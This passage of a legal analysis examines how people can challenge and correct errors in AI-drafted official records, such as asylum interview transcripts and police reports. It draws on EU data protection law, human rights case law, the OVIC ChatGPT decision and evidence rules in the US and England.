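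Deldits also helps show what evidence an applicant should have to provide. The Hungarian authority had already relied on VP's certificates when it granted refugee status. Similarly, the office usually holds the interview recording and the applicant does not. She should have to identify the passage and explain what she said, and the office should then play it. It would be unreasonable to ask her to prove the error with a recording that only the office has.

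### When no recording survives

Neither the GDPR nor the Deldits judgment settles who has the burden of proof if no recording of the interview is available. The office can point out that the person who asks for a correction may have to provide evidence. She can answer that Article 5(2) makes the office responsible for demonstrating accuracy, and that the disputed transcript is not evidence of its own accuracy.

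Other evidence sometimes resolves the matter. The interpreter may remember the answer, or the first AI draft may contain "hit". The next line of the transcript may read, "My sister saw the bruise", which makes little sense after a remark about money.

If the evidence remains evenly balanced, a fair approach would take into account why the recording is missing.

| What happened to the recording | Who should bear the doubt |
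|---|---|
| The office deleted it while she could still challenge the decision | The office |
| The office never made one, although the law required it | The office |
| The office deleted it after every deadline for a challenge had passed | The person, unless she has specific evidence of an error |
| No law required one, and an official took notes instead | Neither automatically; it depends on how the official made and checked the notes |

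Nowak offers some support for the first row. In that case, the CJEU suggested that examination answers lose their value as proof once the procedure is closed and nobody can challenge it. An office that deletes the recording before then destroys evidence it should have expected someone to need.

Once the audio is gone, people could rewrite damaging answers. A man who admitted to the police that he had been at the scene might later insist that the software had dropped the word "not". An office that bears the doubt should therefore not always have to put the other side's version on file. It can instead mark the sentence as disputed and unverifiable, and stop treating it as a reliable statement. The applicant's transcript would not be changed to say "hit", but the office could no longer refuse her claim because of the word "paid".

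### When a note of disagreement is enough

Controllers often offer to add a note to the file instead of changing the record, which is tempting for a busy office because a note requires no investigation. But Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data rectified, and treats a supplementary statement as a way to complete incomplete data. If the recording proves that the applicant said "hit", a note that "the applicant disputes this passage" is not enough, because the false verb would stay on file and a proven mistake would look like a difference of opinion.

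A note is more suitable for an assessment. A social worker may believe that a mother seemed detached from her baby, and the mother may reply that she had not slept for two days. Neither account disproves the other, and a later reader should see both. A note is also the best available option when nobody can establish what a person said.

The note works only if people read it. The office should put it beside the disputed sentence and send it with every copy, since the person who decides will seldom see a letter at the back of a long file. AI software that later summarises the file may keep the social worker's observation and leave out the mother's reply, so anyone who checks the summary should look for such notes.

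### Using the data during a dispute

When a person disputes the accuracy of her data, Article 18 lets her demand that the controller restrict their use while it checks them. The controller can still store the data, but can otherwise use them only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for reasons of important public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction.

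The restriction should prevent the office from refusing the applicant's claim because of the disputed verb until somebody has listened to the recording. Playing the passage takes ten seconds, so the office would have only a weak argument that the important public interest in deciding asylum claims lets it use the verb before then. Accepting that argument would also make the restriction almost useless against public authorities. The restriction covers only the disputed data, so officials can keep working on the rest of the file.

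Restriction can be dangerous in a clinic. If a patient disputes an aspirin allergy that a scribe recorded, hiding the entry could harm her if she is wrong. She could consent to leaving it visible with a warning that the clinic is checking it.

### Telling everyone who has the record

Once the controller has corrected, erased or restricted data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients are. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service (C-154/21), the CJEU held that the right of access normally entitles a person to learn the recipients' actual identity, not only categories such as "public authorities".

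One misheard verb can end up in a translation, a summary and a risk assessment. Article 19 ensures that recipients learn of a correction, but it does not expressly require them to redo work based on the error. Their own duty to keep data accurate fills most of this gap. For example, a women's refuge that learns "pay" should be "hit" can hardly keep relying on a low risk rating based on the old word.

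The definition of "recipient" leaves another gap because it excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law. If an asylum office sends a transcript to an authority investigating one case, the office may have no duty under Article 19 to send that authority the correction. The office should still send it, because the authority may be about to act on a sentence that the office knows is false.

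### Refusals, complaints and courts

A controller that refuses to act must explain why within one month and tell the person that she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court. She can do both, and the authority can order the controller to rectify the data. If the controller's breach has caused her harm, she can claim compensation, but she must prove the harm.

These routes can take years, as OQ's complaint about SCHUFA did. Nowak asked for his data in May 2010, and the CJEU answered the Irish Supreme Court's questions in December 2017.

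Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so if a transcription tool drops the word "not" from a witness's testimony, a party to the case has to ask the court itself for a correction or raise the point on appeal.

Even a successful request changes only the record, so the applicant still has to appeal against the refusal before the deadline. She can use the correction in her appeal as evidence that the office relied on a contradiction she never made.

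### Police files

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), governs police records through each member state's implementing law. The rights it provides resemble those in the GDPR but differ at almost every step.

| Step | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data | Access, for which a full summary can be enough; national law can restrict it |
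| Facts and assessments | No express rule | Police must distinguish them as far as possible |
| Disputed accuracy | Restriction while the controller checks | Restriction in place of erasure if nobody can establish whether the data are accurate |
| Time limit | One month, with an extension of up to two | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipients | The controller tells them, with exceptions | The controller tells them, and they must correct, erase or restrict their own copies |
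| Refusal | The controller gives reasons | National law can let the police withhold reasons, but the person can then go through the supervisory authority |

Article 7 requires police to separate personal data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. The paper *The Law Enforcement Directive* discusses this distinction as one of the Directive's conceptual problems. Software that drafts reports makes the distinction harder to maintain. An officer's notes might read "raised his voice, stepped back; I thought he was frightened". The software could turn this into "The suspect became agitated and retreated", which mixes what she saw with an interpretation she did not make. A police force could set up the software to put observations and assessments in separate fields.

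The same article requires police to check the quality of data, as far as practicable, before sending it. They must also add, as far as possible, the information that the receiving authority needs to judge its accuracy, completeness and reliability. The Directive does not mention AI here, but a prosecutor can judge a report's reliability much better if she knows that software drafted it and that nobody has compared it with the video. So there is a good argument that the police should tell her, even when the AI Act does not require them to tell the suspect.

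The Directive is clearer than the GDPR about data whose accuracy cannot be established. Restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR lasts only while the controller verifies the data, so it does not fit cases where verification will never succeed. Article 16(3) of the Directive covers those cases, and also requires the police to restrict data instead of erasing them if they need to keep them as evidence. Under recital 47, they could move the data to another system or make them unavailable, and the system should clearly show the restriction. A false AI-drafted sentence could then remain as evidence of how the mistake happened, without officers on patrol seeing it as a fact about the suspect.

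Recital 47 also states that rectification should not affect the content of witness testimony. A police force might cite this when it refuses to correct "pay" to "hit". That would misread the recital, which is meant to stop people from changing what a witness said, because correcting the transcript restores her words.

If the police limit a person's access or withhold the reasons for a refusal, Article 17 lets her exercise her rights through the supervisory authority. The authority checks the file for her but may tell her only that it has carried out all necessary verifications, so a suspect might not learn whether the police corrected the sentence. In a 2023 Belgian case (C-333/22), the CJEU held that a person can challenge such an answer in court, so a judge can at least examine whether the authority checked the file properly.

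Finally, Article 18 of the Directive lets member states apply their own procedural rules when the data are in a judicial decision, or in a record or case file in criminal proceedings. Once a police report is in the prosecution file, a suspect may therefore have to ask the prosecutor or the judge to correct it, within the deadlines of criminal procedure. In practice, an ordinary data protection request is often least useful for the reports that can do the most harm. National law can decide how suspects exercise their rights, but under recital 46 any restriction must respect the essence of those rights.

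### A child protection report drafted with ChatGPT

The most detailed regulatory decision on an AI-produced record is OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), from the information commissioner's office in Victoria, Australia. It concerns a report to a children's court about whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere it presented the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

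A team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after the department submitted it, on the day of a further hearing, one of its lawyers read the report and noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, filed a new one and told the people affected. The error did not change the outcome for the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check this, because the department could see only that staff had visited the website, not what they had typed. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details. It found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, and considered both breaches serious.

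OVIC did not accept privacy training and general policies on technology use as reasonable steps. At the time of the incident, the department did not block tools such as ChatGPT and had no rules on their use. OVIC ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using these tools and to block a list of them until 5 November 2026.

The Victorian accuracy rule resembles the GDPR's, although the decision is not an authority on EU law. OVIC treated the description of the parents' ability to care for the child as inaccurate personal information, even though much of it was assessment. This goes further than a cautious reading of Nowak, but it is convincing because the assessment contradicted a fact in the same report and no competent worker would have made it.

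The search for similar reports was less successful. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling and overly positive descriptions, but they often could not tell whether a bad passage came from the software or from poor social work. Newer models leave fewer such clues, so an office that keeps no record of AI use may not be able to find the other people whose files need correcting.

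### European complaints about invented facts

In Europe, the best-known disputes concern chatbots' answers to the public. In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, saying that correction was not possible. In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint after ChatGPT produced a false and defamatory statement about a Norwegian man. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) classifies this case as an AI incident.

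OpenAI's defence would not help an asylum office, because a transcript is a fixed text on file. An official can correct a wrongly transcribed verb without changing the transcription model. A chatbot, by contrast, generates a new answer each time, and its maker may be unable to change one fact inside the model.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists a violation of the accuracy principle among the authority's findings. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the authority's decision as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe on the period when ChatGPT was launched.

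The Court of Rome decided only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The annulment therefore does not mean that invented facts are lawful. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that Ireland's authority became OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The commentary *Establish, Then Escape* finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive.

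That jurisdictional problem should not arise for most official records. The GDPR's rule on lead regulators does not apply when public authorities process data to carry out their public tasks, so the regulator in their own country remains responsible. An applicant in Italy who finds an admission she never made in her asylum file can complain to the Italian regulator, wherever the company that made the software has its European headquarters.

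## Challenging a record at trial or in an asylum case

A court can deal with an error in a record without correcting the record, by letting a party test the disputed sentence, giving the sentence less weight, or excluding it. A hearing can therefore help even when nobody can prove what a person said. A party can also use a hearing to challenge things that the right to rectification does not cover, such as an official's conclusion that an applicant is not credible.

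Suppose the state prosecutes the husband in the earlier example for assaulting his wife. On the recording she says, "He did not hit me that night", which is strong evidence in his favour. The AI-drafted police report has "He did not pay me that night", which removes her denial and suggests a motive for a fight.

### What a fair hearing requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles the husband to an adversarial trial, in which he can know and comment on the prosecution's evidence. It also gives him equality of arms with the prosecution and, under Article 6(3)(d), the chance to question the witnesses against him. Articles 47 and 48 of the EU Charter protect similar rights, but bind member states only when those states apply EU law. An asylum case meets that condition, but a prosecution for ordinary assault often does not.

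People also have rights before an authority makes its decision. Article 41 of the Charter, on good administration, gives them the right to be heard, to see their file, and to receive reasons for the decision. Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies, and in YS the CJEU held that applicants for residence permits could not rely on it against the Dutch authorities. But the right to be heard is also a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they apply that law. In M.M. (C-277/11), an Irish case from 2012, the CJEU confirmed that this principle applies fully to asylum procedures.

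An older British case shows why access to the source matters. In 1987, a four-year-old girl named her abuser in a video-recorded interview. The professionals mistook him for her mother's partner, who had the same first name, and the local authority took her into care. About a year later, her mother's lawyers saw the transcript and realised that she had described someone else. In T.P. and K.M. v. the United Kingdom (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to family life because the authority had not promptly asked a court to decide whether the mother could see the video and transcript.

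### Evidence that the defence cannot examine

The leading judgment on digital evidence is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data showed that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He received the authorities' reports on the data, but not the data themselves.

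The European Court of Human Rights held that the defendant still had an interest in seeing the data behind the reports, even though he had the reports themselves. The right to disclosure is not absolute, and national security, other people's rights or the sheer volume of data can justify withholding material. But the national courts must then make up for the disadvantage to the defence, and the Turkish courts had not done so. They never explained why he could not have the data or answered his request for an independent examination. One appeal court asked for the content of his messages and then ruled before it arrived. The courts also failed to explain how they knew that only members of the organisation used the app, although anyone could download it for about two years.

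The Strasbourg court found the teacher's trial unfair because he had no real opportunity to challenge what the prosecution inferred from the ByLock data. It did not find that the data were wrong. Phone records supported the finding that he had used ByLock, and the court saw too little reason to doubt it. A prosecutor therefore cannot justify withholding a recording just by insisting that the AI-drafted report is accurate.

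Like the ByLock reports, an AI-drafted report is made from a source that the state holds. The recording of one interview is much easier to disclose than data on more than 200,000 users, so the police will seldom have as good a reason to withhold it. If the defence cannot examine the evidence itself, the national courts must give its reliability "the most searching scrutiny".

The European Court of Human Rights assesses whether the proceedings as a whole were fair and leaves the admissibility of evidence to national courts. A defence lawyer can therefore use Yalçınkaya to demand access and reasons, but needs other legal authority to have a report excluded.

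### When a court must exclude evidence

The April 2024 EncroChat judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (C-670/22) goes further. French police had infiltrated EncroChat, a network of modified phones for encrypted messages, and German prosecutors obtained the data on users in Germany. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case*, a national court must exclude evidence if a party cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have "a preponderant influence" on the court's findings of fact. The Court of Justice's press release describes this as a duty to disregard the evidence.

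The test comes from Mantovanelli v. France, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1997. A couple were suing a hospital over their daughter's death, and a court-appointed expert interviewed the staff without the parents present. They could criticise his finished report in court, but the European Court did not consider this an effective way to challenge it. The expert had in practice answered the question before the French court, on a technical subject its judges did not know, and the parents had not been able to question the people he relied on. By the same reasoning, the husband needs more than a chance to tell the court that the police report is wrong.

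EncroChat also has limits, because the CJEU was interpreting the directive on European Investigation Orders, through which one member state obtains evidence from another. The judgment does not directly cover a report that local police write for a local trial, although the husband's lawyer can argue that the same principle applies. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a Paris lawyer and a digital rights adviser, read the judgment as leaving the trial court to assess the integrity of the data, and conclude that EU law gives very little help with the fundamental rights at stake.

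Much then depends on what a trial court accepts as an effective opportunity to comment. Justus Reisinger, a defence lawyer quoted by the criminal justice organisation Fair Trials, complains that lawyers in EncroChat cases receive spreadsheets of messages without the raw data or a record of who handled them. With only a spreadsheet, a defendant can dispute what a message means but not whether it is complete.

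### A test for AI-produced records

Together, the judgments suggest four questions about a disputed sentence.

1. How much does the decision depend on it?
2. Can the party compare it with the source?
3. If not, has the court explained why, and does anything make up for the disadvantage, such as an independent examination or other evidence of what the person said?
4. Has the court answered the party's specific objection?

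If the case depends heavily on a sentence that the party has no effective way to test, the court should exclude that sentence. If the sentence matters less, the court can admit it but give it less weight. If the party can play the recording, the court usually does not need to exclude anything, because it can hear what the person said.

A court deciding how much weight to give a disputed sentence in an AI-produced record should not rely on the software's average accuracy. In a hypothetical example, software produces 1,000 sentences, of which 20 are wrong. The people concerned dispute 16 of the wrong ones, but also 49 of the 980 correct ones, because they misremember or regret what they said. The software is 98% accurate overall, yet about a quarter of the disputed sentences (16 of 65) are wrong. Disputed sentences will have a higher error rate than the record as a whole whenever people are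 more likely to dispute wrong sentences than correct ones.

The table applies the test to the prosecution of the husband.

| What is available | What the defence can do | Reasonable result |
|---|---|---|
| The report and the recording | Play the passage and have an interpreter translate it | The court relies on the recording |
| The report, with a recording that the police refuse to disclose | Ask the court to order disclosure or an independent examination | Exclusion if the report is important and the court allows neither |
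| The report and an officer who remembers the answer | Question her | Her testimony matters more than the report |
| The report and the first AI draft, but no recording | Show what changed and question the officer | Less weight, unless other evidence supports the sentence |
| Only the report, with no witness who remembers the answer | Point to inconsistencies in the text | Exclusion if the sentence is important |

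The wife may also refuse to testify. The European Court of Human Rights then asks whether there was a good reason for her absence, whether her statement was the sole or decisive evidence, and whether enough safeguards made up for the defence being unable to question her. In Schatschaschwili v. Germany (2015), it counted a video recording of a witness's interview as one such safeguard. A written AI draft is a much weaker substitute, because the trial court cannot see her hesitate or hear what the officer asked.

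If the recording is gone, exclusion removes the sentence about money but does not restore his wife's denial, which the husband needs for his defence. An English court can stop a prosecution if the loss of evidence makes a fair trial impossible, but it does so only in exceptional cases. American constitutional law is even stricter. Under Arizona v. Youngblood (1988), the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Deleting audio on a routine schedule would seldom count as bad faith.

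### Who can be questioned about the sentence

A witness can normally be questioned about her own words, but no person chose the word "pay". The defence cannot cross-examine the software that produced it, so they have to piece together an explanation from several people.

| Person | What she may know | What she probably cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| The wife | What she said and meant | How the report came to differ |
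| The officer who signed | What she heard and how she checked the draft | Why the software wrote "pay" |
| The supervisor who approved the report | How the department reviews reports | What the wife said |
| The vendor's engineer | How the software works and which faults are known | What happened in this report, if nobody kept the draft |
| An independent interpreter | What the Spanish words on the recording mean | Anything about the answer, if there is no recording |

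The officer is usually the most important of these witnesses. Her signature proves that she adopted the text and may make her liable for a false statement, but it does not prove that she wrote the sentence, heard the words or compared them with the recording. A defence lawyer should ask about each separately. If the officer does not speak Spanish and relied on the software's translation, she cannot testify from her own knowledge that the wife mentioned money.

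Adoption can still have legal effects. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 803(5), a witness who can no longer remember an event well enough to testify fully may have her earlier record read to the jury. She must have "made or adopted" the record while her memory was fresh, so it need not be in her own words, but it must accurately reflect what she knew at the time. An officer who signed an AI draft without checking a passage will have difficulty showing that the passage reflects what she knew.

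Many defendants never get to ask these questions because their cases end in plea bargains. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, law professor Andrew Ferguson argues that police reports shape decisions long before a trial. Judges use them to decide whether there was probable cause for an arrest and whether to detain someone, and lawyers use them to negotiate pleas. The best time for the husband to ask for the recording is before he responds to any offer from the prosecutor.

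### What courts have said so far

Courts have so far issued few rulings on AI-produced records, and the best-known are American. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. She noted that body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a short description and some images. In a footnote, she wrote that using ChatGPT for such reports further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports did not match the footage.

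Her remark concerned weight rather than admissibility, and she did not establish that ChatGPT had caused any particular error. The example is still useful because she had the footage. Without it, she could have criticised the method but not compared the reports with what happened.

In Kohls v. Ellison, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's entire declaration in January 2025. The expert, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had written it with help from GPT-4o and sworn to it, but it cited articles that did not exist. The judge accepted that this was an honest mistake but considered his credibility destroyed, and she stressed that signing under penalty of perjury is more than a formality. An officer who swears to an AI draft makes the same kind of promise, though a court is less likely to discard all of the officer's observations because of one wrong sentence.

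An earlier New York case, Matter of Weber (2024), concerned an expert who had used Microsoft Copilot to check a financial calculation but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can first hold a hearing on its reliability. No European court appears to have excluded an official record because AI wrote it.

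### The proposed American Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires American expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. The rules are less clear when someone without expertise presents AI output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

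Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for experts to evidence produced by AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, published the first version for comment in August 2025. Many commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad, so the committee redrafted the rule to cover AI instead. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require reasonable notice to the other side.

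The drafting committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it took no action in June and sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The drafting committee scheduled a symposium for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, however, took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

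Even if the federal rule is adopted, it may not cover most AI-drafted police reports. It would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An officer needs no expertise to describe a conversation, so an ordinary narrative would probably fall outside the rule. A translation from Spanish is more likely to be covered, because American courts treat interpreters much like experts.

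The draft's explanatory note is still useful. It tells judges to consider, among other things, what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A defence lawyer can already ask these questions. The answers for Axon's original version of Draft One would have been unfavourable, because it discarded its drafts.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin considers that a reason to apply the rule, and would treat an AI system's statement like an absent person's, with exceptions for reliable evidence.

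His approach is useful for AI-produced records because it covers ordinary statements as well as expert opinions. A court could treat the software as a separate link between the wife and the officer, and the prosecution would have to justify relying on it. Often the easiest way to do that would be to play the recording. But once the officer has signed the report, the prosecution can present the sentence as the officer's own statement, so the court would still have to ask which parts she knew to be true.

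### The English presumption and the Post Office convictions

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had made computer-produced statements inadmissible unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly (Mayer Brown, 2025), but Parliament repealed that section in 1999. The burden now falls on the party challenging the evidence, who often knows the least about the technology.

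The Post Office scandal is the main argument against the presumption. Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and prosecutors used its figures to accuse branch managers of theft and false accounting. There were more than 900 convictions, according to Mayer Brown, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash them. The managers could see that money appeared to be missing but could not examine the system to find out why.

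The government accepts that the scandal exposed the presumption's limits. But according to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government believes the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption could not prevent. This is only partly convincing, because although a dishonest prosecutor can mislead a court under any rule, requiring the prosecution to prove that Horizon was reliable would have made its faults harder to hide. Under the presumption, defendants needed evidence of faults, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of it.

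Reform has been slow. On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew a House of Lords amendment that would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit challenged computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that her supporters expected the minister to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a ministerial letter comparing other countries, including France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a fault could prove it "without having proper access to the system".

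The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Members also discussed the potentially severe consequences of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. This concern is reasonable, since phone records and text messages appear in many trials. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), in force from 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged.

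A distinction in the ministry's call for evidence could ease this concern. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice from a body for expert witnesses, says the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not material that a device merely records. This would work well for interviews, because the prosecution could play a body-camera recording without first proving that the camera worked, but would have to justify relying on the AI-drafted report.

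The presumption also fits generative AI poorly. Probable Futures, an academic project that mentions AI-written witness statements and crime reports, calls the presumption outdated because these systems produce uncertain outputs. A language model can make up a sentence without malfunctioning, so evidence that it was "operating correctly" does not show that the sentence is true.

Another English rule gives the defence some help. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a machine's statement that depends on information from a person is inadmissible as evidence of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. But the section covers only the information that went into the machine. If the wife truthfully said "hit" and the software wrote "pay", the information was accurate and only the output was wrong. The recording would be enough to rebut the presumption. Without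 it, the husband might have to rely on the software's known error rate or on similar mistakes in other reports.

### The asylum applicant's right to comment

Asylum applicants have the right to comment on the record of their interview before the decision, which most people described in official records lack. Regulation (EU) 2024/1348, the Asylum Procedures Regulation, applies to applications lodged since 12 June 2026. Article 14 requires the authority to make an audio recording of the interview and prepare either a transcript or a factual report of its main elements. The applicant can then point out mistranslations, misunderstandings and other factual mistakes, with an interpreter's help if necessary.

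An asylum applicant can challenge the record of her interview at the end of the interview or within a period that the authority sets before the decision. The authority also asks her to confirm that the record correctly reflects the interview. If she refuses, it notes her reasons and can still decide the claim.

This would often be enough to catch the misheard verb. If an interpreter reads the transcript back to her in Spanish and she hears *pagó* ("paid"), she can say that she said *pegó* ("hit"). But if the office gives her a 50-page transcript to sign after a three-hour interview, she may not notice the error. Her signature is then little better as evidence of accuracy than an officer's signature on an AI draft. An office that later relies on her confirmation should be able to show that someone read the text to her and gave her time to respond.

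Her right to comment may also depend on whether the authority recorded the interview. The 2013 directive that the Regulation replaced let member states refuse comments on the transcript if they also made a recording, and authorities may still look for exceptions when the recording is admissible on appeal. A recording is a poor substitute for comments at this stage, because she can use it to prove the mistake only after the office has refused the claim and she has found a lawyer to listen to it.

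The recording is especially important on appeal. In Sacko (C-348/16), a 2017 case under the older directive, the CJEU allowed a court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded appeal without hearing the applicant if the file, including the report or transcript of her interview, was sufficient. A judge could therefore read "he paid me" and reject her appeal without meeting her. Her lawyer should give the court the exact time of the disputed answer and ask it to play the passage. If the transcript and the recording differ, the court should rely on the recording.

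It is less clear whether the right to comment covers an AI summary that the office makes after the interview. If the office uses the summary as its factual report, Article 14 covers it. Leaving out her cousin's arrest would then also breach the duty to include the main elements. But if the office keeps a full transcript and makes a summary for the caseworker, the wording of Article 14 does not appear to cover the summary.

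The office could cite M.M., the Irish case, to support the narrower reading. The CJEU insisted on the right to be heard, but it also held that an authority does not have to show an applicant its reasons for a planned refusal before deciding. The office could describe the summary as a similar internal working note. The applicant can answer that a summary of her words is different from the authority's reasoning about them, and that she knows better than anyone whether the summary leaves out something important.

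An applicant's right to comment on an AI summary of the transcript should depend on how the caseworker uses it. If the caseworker has read the transcript and uses the summary only to find passages, the applicant has already had a chance to comment on the main record. If the caseworker reads the summary instead, it becomes the record on which she decides, and the right to be heard should let the applicant comment on it. An office could avoid the dispute by sending the applicant the summary with the transcript, since checking one more page would add little time.

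An applicant who had no chance to correct the record may still have to show that correcting it could have changed the decision. In M.G. and N.R. (C-383/13 PPU), a 2013 case about detaining migrants, the CJEU held that a breach of the right to be heard invalidates a decision only if the outcome could otherwise have been different. She should therefore tell the court exactly what she would have corrected. If the summary omitted her cousin's arrest over the same leaflet and the office refused her claim because nobody else had been arrested, she has a strong argument that her comment could have changed the result.

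## Running an objection and correction procedure

EU law gives people a right to have a false record corrected, but it does not specify who should receive the complaint, who should play the recording, or what should happen to a decision that relied on the error. Each authority has to decide most of this for itself.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) sort rights to contest along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule fixes details such as notice and deadlines in advance, whereas a standard only grants a right to contest and leaves the procedure to later decision-makers (*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, 2025). The second runs from rights that provide only a procedure to rights that also state the grounds for a challenge. The GDPR's right to rectification gives inaccuracy as a ground but includes few rules beyond a deadline for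 answering. An authority can supply the missing rules by publishing its own procedure, so that applicants know what to expect and caseworkers are more likely to treat the same complaint alike.

The procedure has to work for people outside the office. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes this task from designing tools for expert users to question a system. Linking each sentence of a summary to the recording helps a caseworker, but an applicant who cannot open the caseworker's software needs a copy of the text, a way to object, and someone who must respond. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes a similar view in contestable AI research, that a "human in the loop" is not enough if the people affected cannot argue with those who control the system.

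### An invented case

On 9 February 2027, a man tells an asylum interviewer in Spanish that the police held him for two weeks ("me tuvieron dos semanas"). The software transcribes this correctly but writes "two days" in its summary, and the official who signs the summary misses the mistake.

The office refuses his claim on 3 May, citing an inconsistency between the summary, which records two days of detention, and his application form, which records two weeks. The office adds that the police would not have released him after two days if they had considered him a serious opponent. National law gives him three weeks to appeal, until 24 May.

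| Step | Does EU law require it? | Date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the objection | Yes, but the office chooses what help to offer | 5 May |
| Mark the passage as disputed | He can demand that the office restrict its use; a visible mark is a choice | 5 May |
| Secure the recording, drafts and logs | He can demand that the office keep personal data he needs for a legal claim; doing so unasked is a choice | 5 May |
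| Compare the summary with the recording | The office must check accuracy; using a new reviewer is a choice | 11 May |
| Give a reasoned answer | Yes, normally within a month | 12 May |
| Correct the summary and preserve the old version | It must correct an error; how it preserves the old version is largely a choice | 12 May |
| Tell recipients | Yes, with exceptions; asking them to confirm is a choice | 13 May |
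| Reconsider the refusal | Not under data protection law, but national administrative law may require it | 19 May |
| Search other files for the same fault | The duty to keep data accurate supports it; the method is a choice | 4 June |

The table applies to authorities under the GDPR. For police records, national law determines which steps are compulsory.

When an appeal deadline is running, the office gives itself five working days to answer, because the one-month limit would let it answer after that deadline.

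### Three procedures that already exist

American law has detailed procedures for correcting medical records, credit reports and court transcripts. The table draws on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* and the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure's *The Record On Appeal*.

| | Medical records | Credit reports | Federal court transcripts |
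|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The hospital or clinic | The credit bureau, which also notifies the company that supplied the data | The trial court, if the parties disagree about what happened there |
| Time limit | 60 days, plus up to 30 | 30 days, plus up to 15 | None for the court's decision |
| If the source is missing | No express rule | The bureau deletes or modifies what it cannot verify | The appellant can reconstruct the evidence, and the trial court settles the text |
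| Form of correction | An amendment attached or linked to the original | Deletion or modification | A corrected or supplemental record |
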